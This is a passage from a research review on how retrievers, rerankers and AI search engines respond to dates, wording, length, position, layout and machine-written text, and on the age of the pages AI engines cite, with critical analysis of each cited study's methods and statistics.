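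The models still lost 31.6 to 53.1 points when the question's date was in words, such as "January 16, 2025", and the collection dates were in figures, so they weren't just matching identical strings. The effect also didn't depend on the models remembering the outdated fact from training. On 128 invented records, such as a fictional company that moves its headquarters, at least 94 percent of answers were correct when the newer version had the matching date, but at most 7.4 percent were correct when the older version had it.

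The researchers chose the dates behind these losses because they might mislead, so the losses don't estimate how often live systems go wrong. When both versions had their true collection date, which was the same for both, correct answers were 3.5 to 15.2 points lower than with no collection date. The difference was statistically clear in three of the five models. Putting the word "unknown" in the field also lowered the score, so the extra field itself may have been distracting.

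The result matters for freshness because people mostly ask AI search engines about the present. The date closest to the question is then usually the latest one, so a model that chooses pages by matching dates would appear to favour new ones. Date matching can't fully explain the reversals that Fang and colleagues found, because their prompt gave no date for the question. A model might still have assumed that the user was asking about the present, but their experiment can't show whether it did.

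### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models can write out their reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer. Oh and colleagues ran one of their five models, Qwen3.5 35B, with thinking on and off. Exchanging the dates lowered its score by 30.1 points without thinking and 11.1 points with it. Since the other settings stayed the same, this is good evidence that thinking reduced the effect in this model.

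Reasoning didn't protect every model that uses it. Ministral 3 14B, from the French company Mistral, lost 13.1 points, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano lost 51.8, as much as the worst of the models without reasoning. These models differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The researchers also tested two of the strongest commercial models of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at high and low settings for reasoning effort. On the same 128 Wikipedia pages, the share of correct answers was:

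| Model and effort | Newer version has the matching date | Older version has the matching date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high | 74.6% | 74.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low | 71.5% | 69.1% |

None of these differences is statistically clear. Without the texts, the models got at most 22 percent right, so memorisation alone doesn't explain their scores. On the invented records, both models scored 100 percent at high effort under either arrangement. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 fell to 85.9 percent when the older version had the matching date. Most of that drop came from answers that didn't match the expected wording or that mentioned both facts. Only one of its 256 answers gave just the outdated fact.

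The two most capable models tested were almost never misled by a manipulation that misled the open models in a large share of cases. It is unclear whether this is due to reasoning, size or training, since neither model can run without reasoning. Answering a question from two texts is also a different task from reranking. A model may compare two texts carefully but work more quickly and less carefully when it has to order a hundred, and search companies often use smaller models for reranking because they are cheaper and faster.

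### Answers that are out of date

Language models also make the opposite mistake and rely on old information when newer information is available. Their training text ends at a cutoff date, so it lacks later changes. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested this with questions about German law. In one, a tenant emails an objection to a notice of termination in February 2025. The law required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but from January 2025 an email was enough.

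They asked 115 such questions, all of which depended on a change in the law after the models' cutoff. Without a search, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24 percent, and neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any of them. Even 40 percent is a poor result, because many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer. Web search raised ChatGPT's score to 47 percent and Claude's to 63 percent. When the researchers supplied only the versions of the law in force on the relevant date, both models got at least 83 percent right, so most of the failures came from having the wrong text.

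A model that searches can still give an outdated answer if it doesn't read what it finds. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied 225 facts that changed after the models' training cutoffs. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken the job. The model ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them, and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site.

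When Luna used its normal web search, it opened no page 54 percent of the time. The researchers then gave Luna and six set-ups of open models the same stored search results to compare how each used them. Answers were outdated 6.4 percent of the time when the model had opened no page and 1.3 percent when it cited a page it had opened. This is a correlation, since models may skip reading on different kinds of question, but a direct test also suggests that having the right page helps. When Gemma 4 31B had to find that page itself, it endorsed an outdated claim about a sports transfer in 14 of 50 cases. When the page was already in its prompt, it did so in none. Qwen3 8B, a smaller model, still endorsed the outdated claim in 8 of 49 cases with the page in its prompt.

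Errors of this kind are a good reason to teach models to pay attention to dates. FreshPrompt, a method that Vu, Iyyer and colleagues introduced in *FreshLLMs* (2024), does this by putting search results into the prompt with their dates, ordered from oldest to newest so that the newest is closest to the question. It also includes worked examples of finding the most relevant and up-to-date answer, which is what a careful researcher would look for when asked who runs PayPal. FreshPrompt uses publication dates, which are a better guide to the age of the information than collection dates.

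The same approach can hurt when the answer depends on older information. Another 197 of the German questions required an old version of the law. In one, a police officer orders a blood test in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful because an exception for certain traffic offences took effect only that August. A search that returns the current statute would lead to the wrong answer.

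On these questions, models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on a 0-to-1 scale when the events took place after October 2014 than when they took place earlier. The other set-ups showed no significant difference. Prior and colleagues suspect that web search favours fresh pages and so returns current law too often, but they call their evidence of recency bias mixed. Old versions of statutes may instead be harder to find online. Germany has no official public database of them in machine-readable form, and the researchers had to use a private website.

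### Newer pages that miss the point

The case that matters most for relevance is a fresh page that doesn't answer the question competing with an older page that does. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. They used 144 questions about fast-changing facts and surrounded the pages containing the answer with various kinds of misleading pages.

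One kind of page was outdated. Another covered a similar subject but didn't meet the exact terms of the question, and the researchers chose pages of this kind that were newer than the correct one where they could. Their example concerns the record for Album of the Year wins. An older page says two people are tied with four, and a page from 2026 names Taylor Swift, but she has the most wins only among artists.

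GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8 percent of questions correctly when it had only the right pages. Its accuracy fell to 64.6 percent when outdated pages were added, and to 55.6 percent with a mixture of outdated pages and these newer, off-target ones. The effect of the mixture varied by model, since Qwen3.8 27B scored 63.9 percent with outdated pages and 61.8 percent with the mixture.

This is useful evidence that newer pages can lead a model away from the right answer, but it doesn't show that their dates were the cause. A page that is slightly off-target can mislead a model whatever its age. To test the effect of dates, the researchers needed to give the same off-target pages older dates and check whether they misled the models less often. They also scored answers instead of rankings, so the result doesn't show whether a reranker would put the newer page first.

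Hu and colleagues tested dates separately in the condition that paired correct pages only with outdated ones. Swapping the dates of the correct and outdated pages, with the text unchanged, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. They take this as a sign that models judge evidence by surface signals instead of content. That seems too harsh for this test. If two pages name different chief executives, their dates may be the only way to tell which is current, and a careful person who saw the wrong dates would make the same mistake. The result shows that models use dates, but not that they give dates too much weight.

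The harder conditions included old claims with new dates and false claims that a language model had written into real pages. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy fell to 43.1 percent under these conditions, and to 34.0 percent when the researchers also hid the web addresses. The researchers added both kinds of page together, so the figures don't isolate the effect of re-dating an old claim.

The evidence that dates influence models is strong, but the evidence that dates displace relevance is weaker. None of these studies tests a current reranker on a choice between a fresh passage with a low relevance grade and an old one with a high grade. The TREC grades would make this test straightforward. Researchers could take pairs with grades of, say, 1 and 3, try every arrangement of dates, and measure how large a difference in relevance a newer date can overcome.

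### Where the preference might come from

Researchers have proposed causes for recency bias but have hardly tested them. Fang and colleagues suggest that models may learn it from their training text or acquire it in some other way. On the web, later pages often correct earlier ones, and people often describe the latest version of something as the best. A model trained to predict such text could learn to associate recent dates with better information.

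Training text can also bias a model toward older information. Prior and colleagues cite a study by Vladika and colleagues in which eight major models often gave outdated verdicts on medical questions, apparently because older literature dominates their training data. A model can recall an old fact better than a new one and still prefer the more recently dated of two passages. An explanation based on training data therefore doesn't predict much unless it specifies which associations the model learned and when it uses them.

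Another possible cause of the preference for recent dates is instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests rather than just continue text. This stage often uses people's ratings, and if raters prefer answers that seem current, the model may learn to look for signs of currency. This is plausible because people who voted on AI search answers sometimes preferred fresher sources. Researchers could test it by giving the same pairs of dated passages to a model before and after instruction tuning. A large difference in reversal rates would suggest that the tuning is responsible, while similar rates would suggest that the preference comes from the earlier training text. None of the studies here made that comparison.

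Models may also learn to favor newer pages when they learn to search. Hu and colleagues examined two earlier test sets for questions about changing facts and found that nearly all the misleading pages were older than the correct ones. A model could do well on these tests by always trusting the newest page. If developers train or select models on questions like these, they reward this kind of shortcut learning, though the finding doesn't show that any particular model learned the shortcut this way.

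A fourth possibility is that choosing the newer passage is a reasonable guess. When two passages seem equally good and the prompt doesn't specify a time period, the newer one is slightly more likely to be correct. On this view, many of the reversals between equally relevant passages are harmless tie-breaks. The models kept at least three quarters of their original choices despite a 45-year gap, which fits this explanation. It doesn't explain the results with exchanged collection dates, where the models used the date despite the prompt's explanation that it was no guide to the content.

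Looking inside the models may eventually help separate these causes. Walters and colleagues gave three open models a prompt that named a footballer's old club and a page that named his new one. They estimated how strongly each of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, supported each club. In Qwen3 8B's failures, the new club ranked ahead early in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few. The page had therefore influenced the model even when the answer was wrong. In Gemma 4 31B, the old club rose first and stayed ahead. The researchers did not alter the layers to see whether the answer changed, so their results describe how the failures unfold but do not establish the cause. They varied whether the page was present, not its date, but the same method could show where in the calculation a new date starts to count in a passage's favour.

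## Other surface cues: wording, length, order and layout

Besides dates, retrievers and language models respond to a passage's wording, length, authorship, layout and position in the results. Most of these cues are harder to isolate than a date because rewording or shortening a passage usually changes its content too. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what each experiment held fixed.

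### Repeating the question

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which of two contradictory web passages a model's answer agrees with. They collected yes-or-no questions on which websites disagree, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer, and gave a model one passage for each side. They paired each passage with at least five opposing passages and showed each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it.

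Next they edited the passages on the "yes" side, mostly with another language model, and measured the change in win rate. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a passage, which should make almost no difference. Compared with that control, edits that tied a passage more closely to the question raised its win rate substantially. One of these edits only added an opening line stating that the text was about the question, followed by the question. Edits that make a text more credible to people, such as adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral, had no effect or lowered the win rate.

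Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance, but the added line strengthens only a proxy for relevance, the overlap between the wording of the passage and the question. The line doesn't change the evidence about aspartame, so the passage is no more relevant to the reader's need.

The finding about credibility is weaker. The editing model had instructions to add references without changing the content, so the references added no evidence, and a careful reader might ignore them too. The neutral rewrites also softened some claims. In one original passage, a landline is "probably more secure than a cell phone", while in the neutral version landlines only "may offer more secure communication". A passage with weaker claims would probably win less often whatever its tone. All five models in the study date from 2023.

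Some models can judge even gibberish relevant if it contains the query. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) generated passages of 100 random English words for 53 TREC queries and inserted the matching query at a random point in each. They then asked models to grade the passages on the TREC scale from 0 to 3, where the correct grade was always 0. With the simplest of three prompts, GPT-4 gave about 26 percent of the passages a 3. It made fewer such errors with the other two prompts, and when the query's words were scattered through the passage instead of kept together. GPT-4o, a later model, mostly avoided these errors.

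They also inserted queries into real passages that both the human judges and the model had graded 0. More of these grades rose, but mostly just to 1. Unlike a 3 for random words, a 1 here is hard to call an error, because it means that a passage seems to be on the subject but doesn't answer the query, which is arguably true of a passage that now contains the query.

Unedited passages showed a similar pattern. Among passages that human judges considered irrelevant, those GPT-4 labeled relevant contained 80 percent of the query's words on average, compared with 69 percent for the rest. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 labeled 53 percent of all the passages relevant, while the judges labeled 33 percent relevant. Overall, it still agreed with the judges about as well as people agreed with each other in earlier studies. A developer who checked only overall agreement would therefore miss the problem,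 and a ranker trained on GPT-4's labels could learn to reward passages for repeating the query's words.

Whether matching words are part of relevance depends on the query. If someone searches for a part number, a page without that number is probably about a different part, so an exact match is close to a requirement. If someone searches for "notebook computer", a page about laptops may be just as good. One test is whether a page would become less useful if its author replaced the matching words but kept the information. It would for a part number but not for a copied question. Alaofi and colleagues cite evidence that matching words also influence human judges, so human grades probably contain some of the same bias.

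### Short passages and early answers

Retrievers that rely on embedding similarity, known as dense retrievers, have preferences of their own. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested what such retrievers respond to by building pairs of documents from Wikipedia text, with 250 questions per test. In the tests below, both documents contain the answer:

| Cue | Version with the higher score | Version with the lower score | Same in both |
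|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer sentence alone | Answer sentence, then other sentences from the article | Answer sentence comes first |
| Position | Answer sentence at the start | Answer sentence at the end | All the sentences |
| Exact name | Subject's name as in the question | Another form of the name | The rest of the text |
| Repetition | Two extra sentences that name the subject | Two extra sentences that don't | Answer sentence |

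The researchers report these effects as $t$ statistics, which grow with the number of questions and so aren't a good measure of size on their own. Dividing $t$ by the square root of the number of questions gives the average difference in standard deviations. For Dragon+, one of the best retrievers they tested, matching a short form of a name gave a $t$ of 16.62, so the average advantage was $16.62/\sqrt{250} \approx 1.05$ standard deviations. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the exact match scored higher for about 85 percent of the questions. This doesn't measure how many places a passage would gain in a real list.

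A preference for the shorter version can be reasonable, since a passage also gets a lower grade on the TREC scale if its answer is hidden among other material. The preference becomes harmful when the short passage doesn't contain the answer, and Fayyaz and colleagues tested that case by combining several cues. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the title twice and added that the game had received mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, but in the middle of eight sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher only 0.4 to 8.0 percent of the time. This was a stress test, and the rates don't estimate how often search fails, because few real articles about a town include a fact about a video game.

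Part of the explanation is that the retriever has to compress a whole passage into one vector. Some retrievers do this by averaging. Suppose a passage has $n$ sentences of equal length with vectors $\mathbf{s}_1, \dots, \mathbf{s}_n$, and the retriever scores it by multiplying its average vector with the query vector $\mathbf{q}$:

$$\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{q}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{s}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{s}_i$$

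The passage's score is then the average of its sentences' scores. Suppose the answer sentence scores 0.9, a sentence that only names the subject scores 0.6, and an unrelated sentence scores 0.1. Adding eight unrelated sentences around the answer lowers the passage's score from 0.9 to $(0.9 + 8 \times 0.1)/9 \approx 0.19$, well below the 0.6 of a document that only names the subject. Repeating the subject raises the score for the same reason. An answer followed by two unrelated sentences scores 0.37, while one followed by two sentences that name the subject scores 0.70.

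Real retrievers are more complicated because each word's vector depends on the whole passage. Averaging also ignores order, so it can't explain why an answer at the start scores higher than the same answer at the end. Most of the retrievers in the study use the vector of one special summary token instead of an average, and that vector has to hold just as much material. Coelho and colleagues, cited by Fayyaz and colleagues, report that the preference for early text appears during pretraining and grows stronger when developers train on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. Compression into one vector can't be the whole cause, because ColBERT, one of the eight retrievers, keeps a separate vector for every token and still chose the right document only 7.6 percent of the time.

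A retrieval error of this kind can lead to a wrong answer. GPT-4o answered 93.6 percent of the questions correctly when given the document with the right information. When the researchers added a false answer to the short, repetitive document, every retriever ranked that document above the correct one in every pair, and GPT-4o did worse with it than with no document. But GPT-4o saw only one document at a time, and a system that gives the model ten documents might still include the right one.

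### Machine-written text

In 2024, Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers tend to rank a language model's rewrite of a passage above the human original, even though both mean the same thing. They called this source bias. It could push human writing lower in search results without anyone intending it, so researchers soon looked for a cause.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, proposed that retrievers reward predictable text. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

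$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to each word after seeing the earlier ones. If every word has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Machine-written text usually has a lower perplexity than human text. Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures and measured perplexity with a variant in which the model fills in masked words. Lower temperatures gave more predictable rewrites, which got higher relevance scores from a retriever called ANCE. The correlation was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections, but it compares averages for each temperature and so leaves out the variation between individual passages.

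They also estimated the effect of perplexity with an instrumental variable, meaning a variable that influences the outcome only through the suspected cause. Their instrument was whether a human or a machine had written the passage. With only two groups, the estimate amounts to:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{average score}_{\text{machine}} - \text{average score}_{\text{human}}}{\text{average PPL}_{\text{machine}} - \text{average PPL}_{\text{human}}}$$

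The effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection. The other eight results were unclear, including two that were positive. The method also assumes that machine rewrites score higher than the originals only because of their perplexity, which is the point that most needs proof. If another difference, such as length or vocabulary, also raises their scores, the formula attributes that effect to perplexity too.

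A more direct test found no sign of the effect. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, used the retriever's own network to measure the perplexity of human and machine versions of the same passages. They then counted how often the more predictable version got the higher relevance score, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. With the retriever Contriever on a collection of scientific claims, it happened 42.2 percent of the time, or 46.1 percent after training on MS MARCO.

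They did reproduce the preference itself in four retrievers trained on MS MARCO. Retrievers trained without relevance labels gave mixed results, and Contriever's preference changed with its training. The table shows how often each version of the correct passage came first on a collection of search questions with Wikipedia passages:

| Contriever's training | Human version first | Machine version first |
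|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Human passages from the same collection | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Machine rewrites of those passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently moves rankings towards machine-written text, but in their first-place results the preference moved towards machine text in five of eight cases (four retrievers on two collections) and away from it in three. Some of the retrievers they trained themselves also became very poor at retrieval. One ranked the human version of the right passage first for 9 of 300 queries (3.0 percent) and the machine version first for 20 (6.7 percent).

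A larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), compared 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written passages in the top five places on every collection, while results for the other eight varied. The researchers then trained three label-free retrievers on MS MARCO, and the preference moved towards machine text in 34 of 42 retriever-collection pairs. Machine rewrites are often shorter than the originals, but making them longer did not reverse the preference.

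They explain this as shortcut learning. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant are more predictable on average than the rest and use slightly rarer words, and machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever trained to separate relevant passages from the others can learn to use these features as well as meaning. But the correlation between perplexity and the retrievers' scores was only −0.02 to −0.03, so perplexity alone accounts for about a thousandth of the variation at most. Other features of the text must account for most of the effect. Part of the effect may be legitimate, since annotators might choose clearly written passages because they are more useful.

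Later work has therefore confirmed the original finding for retrievers trained on MS MARCO, but not for neural retrievers in general. It has given much less support to the explanation based on predictability.

### Order and headings in an AI search agent

People's clicks depend on a result's position in the list, and language models also cite pages near the top more often. In *CITECHOICE*, a September preprint, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested how much of this difference in citations comes from position itself. They had an agent built on GPT-5.4 answer 129 everyday questions using a search service that returned five results per search. The agent cited 85.1 percent of the pages in first place and 42.8 percent of those in fifth. However, search services put better pages first, so this gap reflects both position and quality.

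To separate the two, they picked 113 pairs of pages from the same searches in which both pages supported the same fact. A person who later checked the pairs without seeing the ranks or citations confirmed 103 of them. The researchers replayed each saved conversation with the two pages in either order, and with one page's text either as plain paragraphs or with headings and lists. They kept everything else identical and had the model write only the final answer again.

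| Comparison | Difference for the page | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First against fifth place, original searches | +42.3 points cited | – |
| Above instead of below its rival, 113 pairs | +7.9 points cited | 1.1 to 14.9 |
| Above instead of below its rival, 56 other pairs | 0.0 points cited | −5.4 to 5.4 |
| Headings and lists instead of paragraphs | +4.5 points cited | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Headings and lists instead of paragraphs | +0.50 citation markers per answer | 0.20 to 0.84 |

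The 7.9-point gap is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the repeat on other pairs found no effect. Comparing it with the 42.3 points is somewhat unfair, because many swaps moved a page by only one or two places. The gap was 30 points in the ten pairs that swapped first and fifth place, but the nine swaps of that length in the repeat showed almost no effect. Position may matter in some conversations, but the raw gap is not a reliable measure of how much.

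Raw gaps also vary between systems. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) examines the commercial product and measures position by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen cited page ranks above a randomly chosen uncited one. An AUC of 0.5 means that position carries no information. The AUC was 0.561 for ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and 0.623 for 5.5 Instant, while publication date did no better than chance. Both models still cited about a fifth to a quarter of the pages below 15th place. In the lists that Chen and Koudas recorded, by contrast, ChatGPT's model rarely cited pages in places 11 to 20.

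Headings and lists had a clearer effect than order, but a narrow one. A page rewritten with them got about half a citation marker more per answer, in answers that typically had 29 markers. The total number of markers didn't rise, and the rival page lost almost none. In one pair of pages about the rule that a passport must be valid for six months, the agent never cited the target page when its text was in paragraphs, but cited it three or four times when the text had headings and lists. Across all the pairs, though, Selvam and Ghosh could not establish that the new layout made a page more likely to be cited at least once.

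They also could not show that layout was the cause, because a language model had written both versions and the wording differed. They therefore ran a stricter test that kept the words the same and made each sentence a list item. Across all 113 pairs, this raised the share of answers that cited the page by 6.7 percentage points. In a subset of 30 pairs that they ran twice, the share fell by 1.7 points the first time and 8.3 the second. They also mention an experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues that used two documents at a time, in which changing only the formatting made little difference.

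These replays changed the text only after the agent had retrieved it, so they can't show whether headings help an agent find a live page. In a field result described by Search Engine Journal, the search-data company Ahrefs reported that pages AI systems cited were about three times as likely as others to contain a machine-readable description of their content, but that adding one did not clearly increase citations.

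Citations also vary by chance. When Selvam and Ghosh generated 120 answers a second time from identical inputs, 18 of them differed from the first run in whether they cited the target page. A publisher who adds headings to a page and then sees it cited in one answer therefore can't tell whether the headings helped.

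## What AI search engines cite in practice

In the most direct comparison so far, AI search engines cited newer pages than Google ranked for the same queries. Experiments that swapped dates have shown that a date alone can change a language model's choice, but a list of citations doesn't show why an engine chose each page. A newer page may also answer the query better, come from a stronger website, or match the search because the engine added the current year to it.

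### The age of cited pages

*Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI engines with Google on consumer electronics and cars. For each subject, the team used 100 queries that asked for a ranking, such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones". They collected up to ten pages per query from each system, taking the top results from Google and the cited pages from the AI engines. Chen and Koudas, who were both on the team, later wrote *What Drives AI Citations?*

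| System | Electronics, median age | Electronics, pages with a date | Cars, median age | Cars, pages with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days | 93% | 148 days | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 93% | 162 days | 73% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 days | 63% | 217 days | 43% |
| Google | 130 days | 62% | 493 days | 44% |

They took each page's date from its code or visible text and counted the days from that date to their crawler's visit. The median excludes pages where they found no usable date.

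These omissions weaken the comparison. For cars, more than half of the pages from Google (519 of 932) and Perplexity (377 of 657) had no usable date, so the true median could be almost any age. For electronics, 362 of Google's 941 pages had no date. If all of those were newer than the dated pages, Google's true median would be the age of the page about a fifth of the way through the dated pages, ordered from newest to oldest. If they were all older, it would be the age of the page about four fifths of the way through. Both cases are extreme, but pages without dates are unlikely to be a random sample. For example, magazines usually date their reviews, while manufacturers may not date their product pages.

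Chen and colleagues tried to allow for this with a freshness score. They averaged $1/(1+\text{age in days})$ over the dated pages, then multiplied the result by the share of pages with a date. Multiplying by that share counts every undated page as zero, as if it were infinitely old. The score also depends heavily on the newest pages, since one page published today counts as much as 100 pages that are 99 days old. In electronics, GPT-4o came first on this score, although Claude's median page was more than two weeks newer.

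When a page had both a publication date and a modification date, the researchers used the publication date. A buying guide published in 2022 and revised last week would count as several years old. If Google ranks more of these updated guides than the AI engines cite, part of the age gap between Google's results and the AI engines' citations comes from the dating method.

Even when a page's date is correct, the engine may have used an older stored copy of the text. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI engines by asking about a page, changing it, and asking again later. OpenAI's engine gave updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. In a second test, on 90 real home pages that change often, 65 percent of Anthropic's answers came from a stored copy more than an hour old. Only 7 percent came from a copy more than a week old, so stored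 copies can't explain differences of 50 or 300 days, though they matter more for breaking news.

Seer Interactive's *Study* (2026) reports that 75 percent of 7,683 pages cited by ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity had been updated within the previous year. Seer is a marketing agency that advises companies on their visibility in AI answers, so it has an interest in persuading them that their pages need work. The figure also lacks a baseline. If 75 percent of all pages on those subjects had been updated that recently, an engine that picked pages at random would produce the same result.

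### Other reasons for citing newer pages

Chen and colleagues gave every system the same queries, so the choice of queries can't by itself explain the difference between Google and the AI engines. But the AI engines may have served these queries better than Google did by citing newer pages. A ranking of cars from 493 days ago, for example, probably leaves out the latest models. To find a recency bias, the researchers would have needed queries with settled answers. They conclude that freshness is a particularly important ranking factor in AI search, but the ages of cited pages alone can't establish that.

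Four Chinese AI search engines tended to cite newer pages for more time-sensitive queries. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), company researchers in Beijing, sent 614 queries to Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen for their study *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* The median cited page was 18 days old for highly time-sensitive queries, 52 days for moderately time-sensitive ones and 101 days for the rest. Even among pages from the same website, those cited for highly time-sensitive queries were about 45 days newer on average than those cited for the least time-sensitive ones. These results are consistent with engines adjusting freshness to the query, but subjects that change quickly also have more new pages to cite.

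The preference for fresh pages may also come from the engine's own searches, since some of ChatGPT's search queries include the current year or what seems to be a time window. If so, retraining the answering model would do little to remove it.

AI engines also cite different kinds of website than Google does. In a separate test with 300 electronics queries, Chen and colleagues classified 34 percent of Google's results as social or community pages, compared with 8 percent of GPT-4o's citations and 1 percent of Claude's. Independent media supplied 41 percent of Google's results, 57 percent of GPT-4o's citations and 65 percent of Claude's. Magazines often publish new rankings, while an old forum thread can stay online for years without changes. An engine that favored magazines for their product tests would therefore cite newer pages even if it didn't use dates to select them.

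A website's credibility may also matter. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 61,212 references in 7,583 AI summaries on Google's results pages. The websites cited in the summaries were systematically more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page. If credible websites also update their pages more often, a preference for credibility would look like a preference for freshness.

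One way to separate these explanations is to compare the pages an engine cited with pages it retrieved for the same question but did not cite. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, publication date did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. This is evidence against a strong date preference in the final choice, but the comparison includes only retrieved pages, so dates could still matter at an earlier stage. Other features did somewhat better. The researchers asked each of 80 questions 20 times, and a page that ChatGPT retrieved in more of the other runs was more likely to be cited. With ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, the more frequently retrieved page was the cited one in 65 percent of comparisons between a cited and an uncited page.

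Counting citations may also exaggerate the influence of new pages, because an engine can cite a page and take little from it. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) scored how much each cited page seemed to shape the answer, based partly on how often the answer referred to it and how much wording the two shared. News sites were cited often but averaged only 0.07, compared with 0.21 for encyclopedias. These averages compare types of website rather than ages, but Zhen and colleagues measured age directly and found almost no correlation between a page's age and how much of it the answer used.

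### Comparing pages on the same website

Chen and Koudas controlled for differences between websites by comparing each page only with others on the same site. From 24 June to 21 September 2026, they sent questions every day to the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. Most of the data came from questions about US home internet, and a smaller set came from 55 questions about software that helps architecture, engineering and construction firms write proposals.

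For page $p$ on website $w$, their model is:

$$\log_2(1+c_{pw}) = \alpha_w + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_{pw}$$

Here $c_{pw}$ is the number of times the engines cited the page, $\alpha_w$ is a baseline for the website, and each $x$ is a feature of the page, such as its age or length. The baseline accounts for citations a website gets because it is famous, so the $\beta$ values reflect only differences between its pages. A coefficient of $\beta$ corresponds to $100(2^{\beta}-1)$ percent more citations for each standard deviation increase in the feature. The main analysis used 12,038 pages on 1,120 websites, and every page had at least two citations.

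With fourteen features, one or two could easily seem important by luck. Chen and Koudas therefore called an effect real only if it passed five tests:

1. The effect stays statistically significant after a correction for the number of features tested.
2. A model that discards weak predictors keeps the feature in at least 60 percent of 200 random resamples of the data (stability selection).
3. The effect remains after a flexible machine-learning model has accounted for all the other variables (double machine learning).
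4. The curve relating the feature to citations rises or falls throughout, or changes direction only once.
5. The effect has the same sign in at least four of five variants of the data, such as one limited to pages with five or more citations.

| Feature | Home internet | Tests passed | Proposal software | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-matching paragraph | +15.5% | 5 | +12.9% | 5 |
| Title matches a question | +14.1% | 5 | +26.4% | 5 |
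| Greater page age | −5.1% | 4 | −2.8% | 1 |
| FAQ block | −3.4% | 2 | −1.9% | 2 |
| Structured data | −5.3% | 2 | +16.2% | 2 |

The first three rows give the change per standard deviation, and the last two compare pages with and without the feature. Structured data is machine-readable code that describes a page's content. Chen and Koudas measured the best-matching paragraph by calculating the embedding similarity between every paragraph and every question and taking the highest value.

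Older pages received slightly fewer citations, but the effect of age failed the stability test in the home internet data and passed only one test in the smaller set. Greater age was associated with 4.2 percent fewer citations from ChatGPT and 5.2 percent fewer from Gemini. For Perplexity, it was associated with 1.9 percent more, but that result was statistically unclear. In this model, a paragraph match about a third of a standard deviation better offsets one standard deviation of additional page age.

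*What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (Moore and Dunne, 2026) used a larger dataset and found a different result for age. It analysed about two million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI search over six months. Moore and Dunne work at Discovered Labs, a company that tracks how often AI engines cite its clients, and their questions came from the markets of nineteen business-software companies. The median age of cited pages ranged from 5.1 months (Claude) to 8.0 months (ChatGPT). But among pages on the same website, older pages received about 4 percent more citations per standard deviation of age.

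Moore and Dunne then split the citations by date while keeping the same set of pages. Greater age was associated with about 25 percent more citations before April 2026 and 9 percent fewer in April, so they treat the effect of age as unreliable. One likely cause is that older pages had more time to collect citations. A page published in March could not have been cited the previous November, but it could compete with older pages throughout April. The same problem could affect Chen and Koudas's totals, in which case 5.1 percent would underestimate the disadvantage of older pages. Moore and Dunne also give two conflicting estimates for page length, one clearly significant and one not, so the smaller effects in their paper deserve caution.

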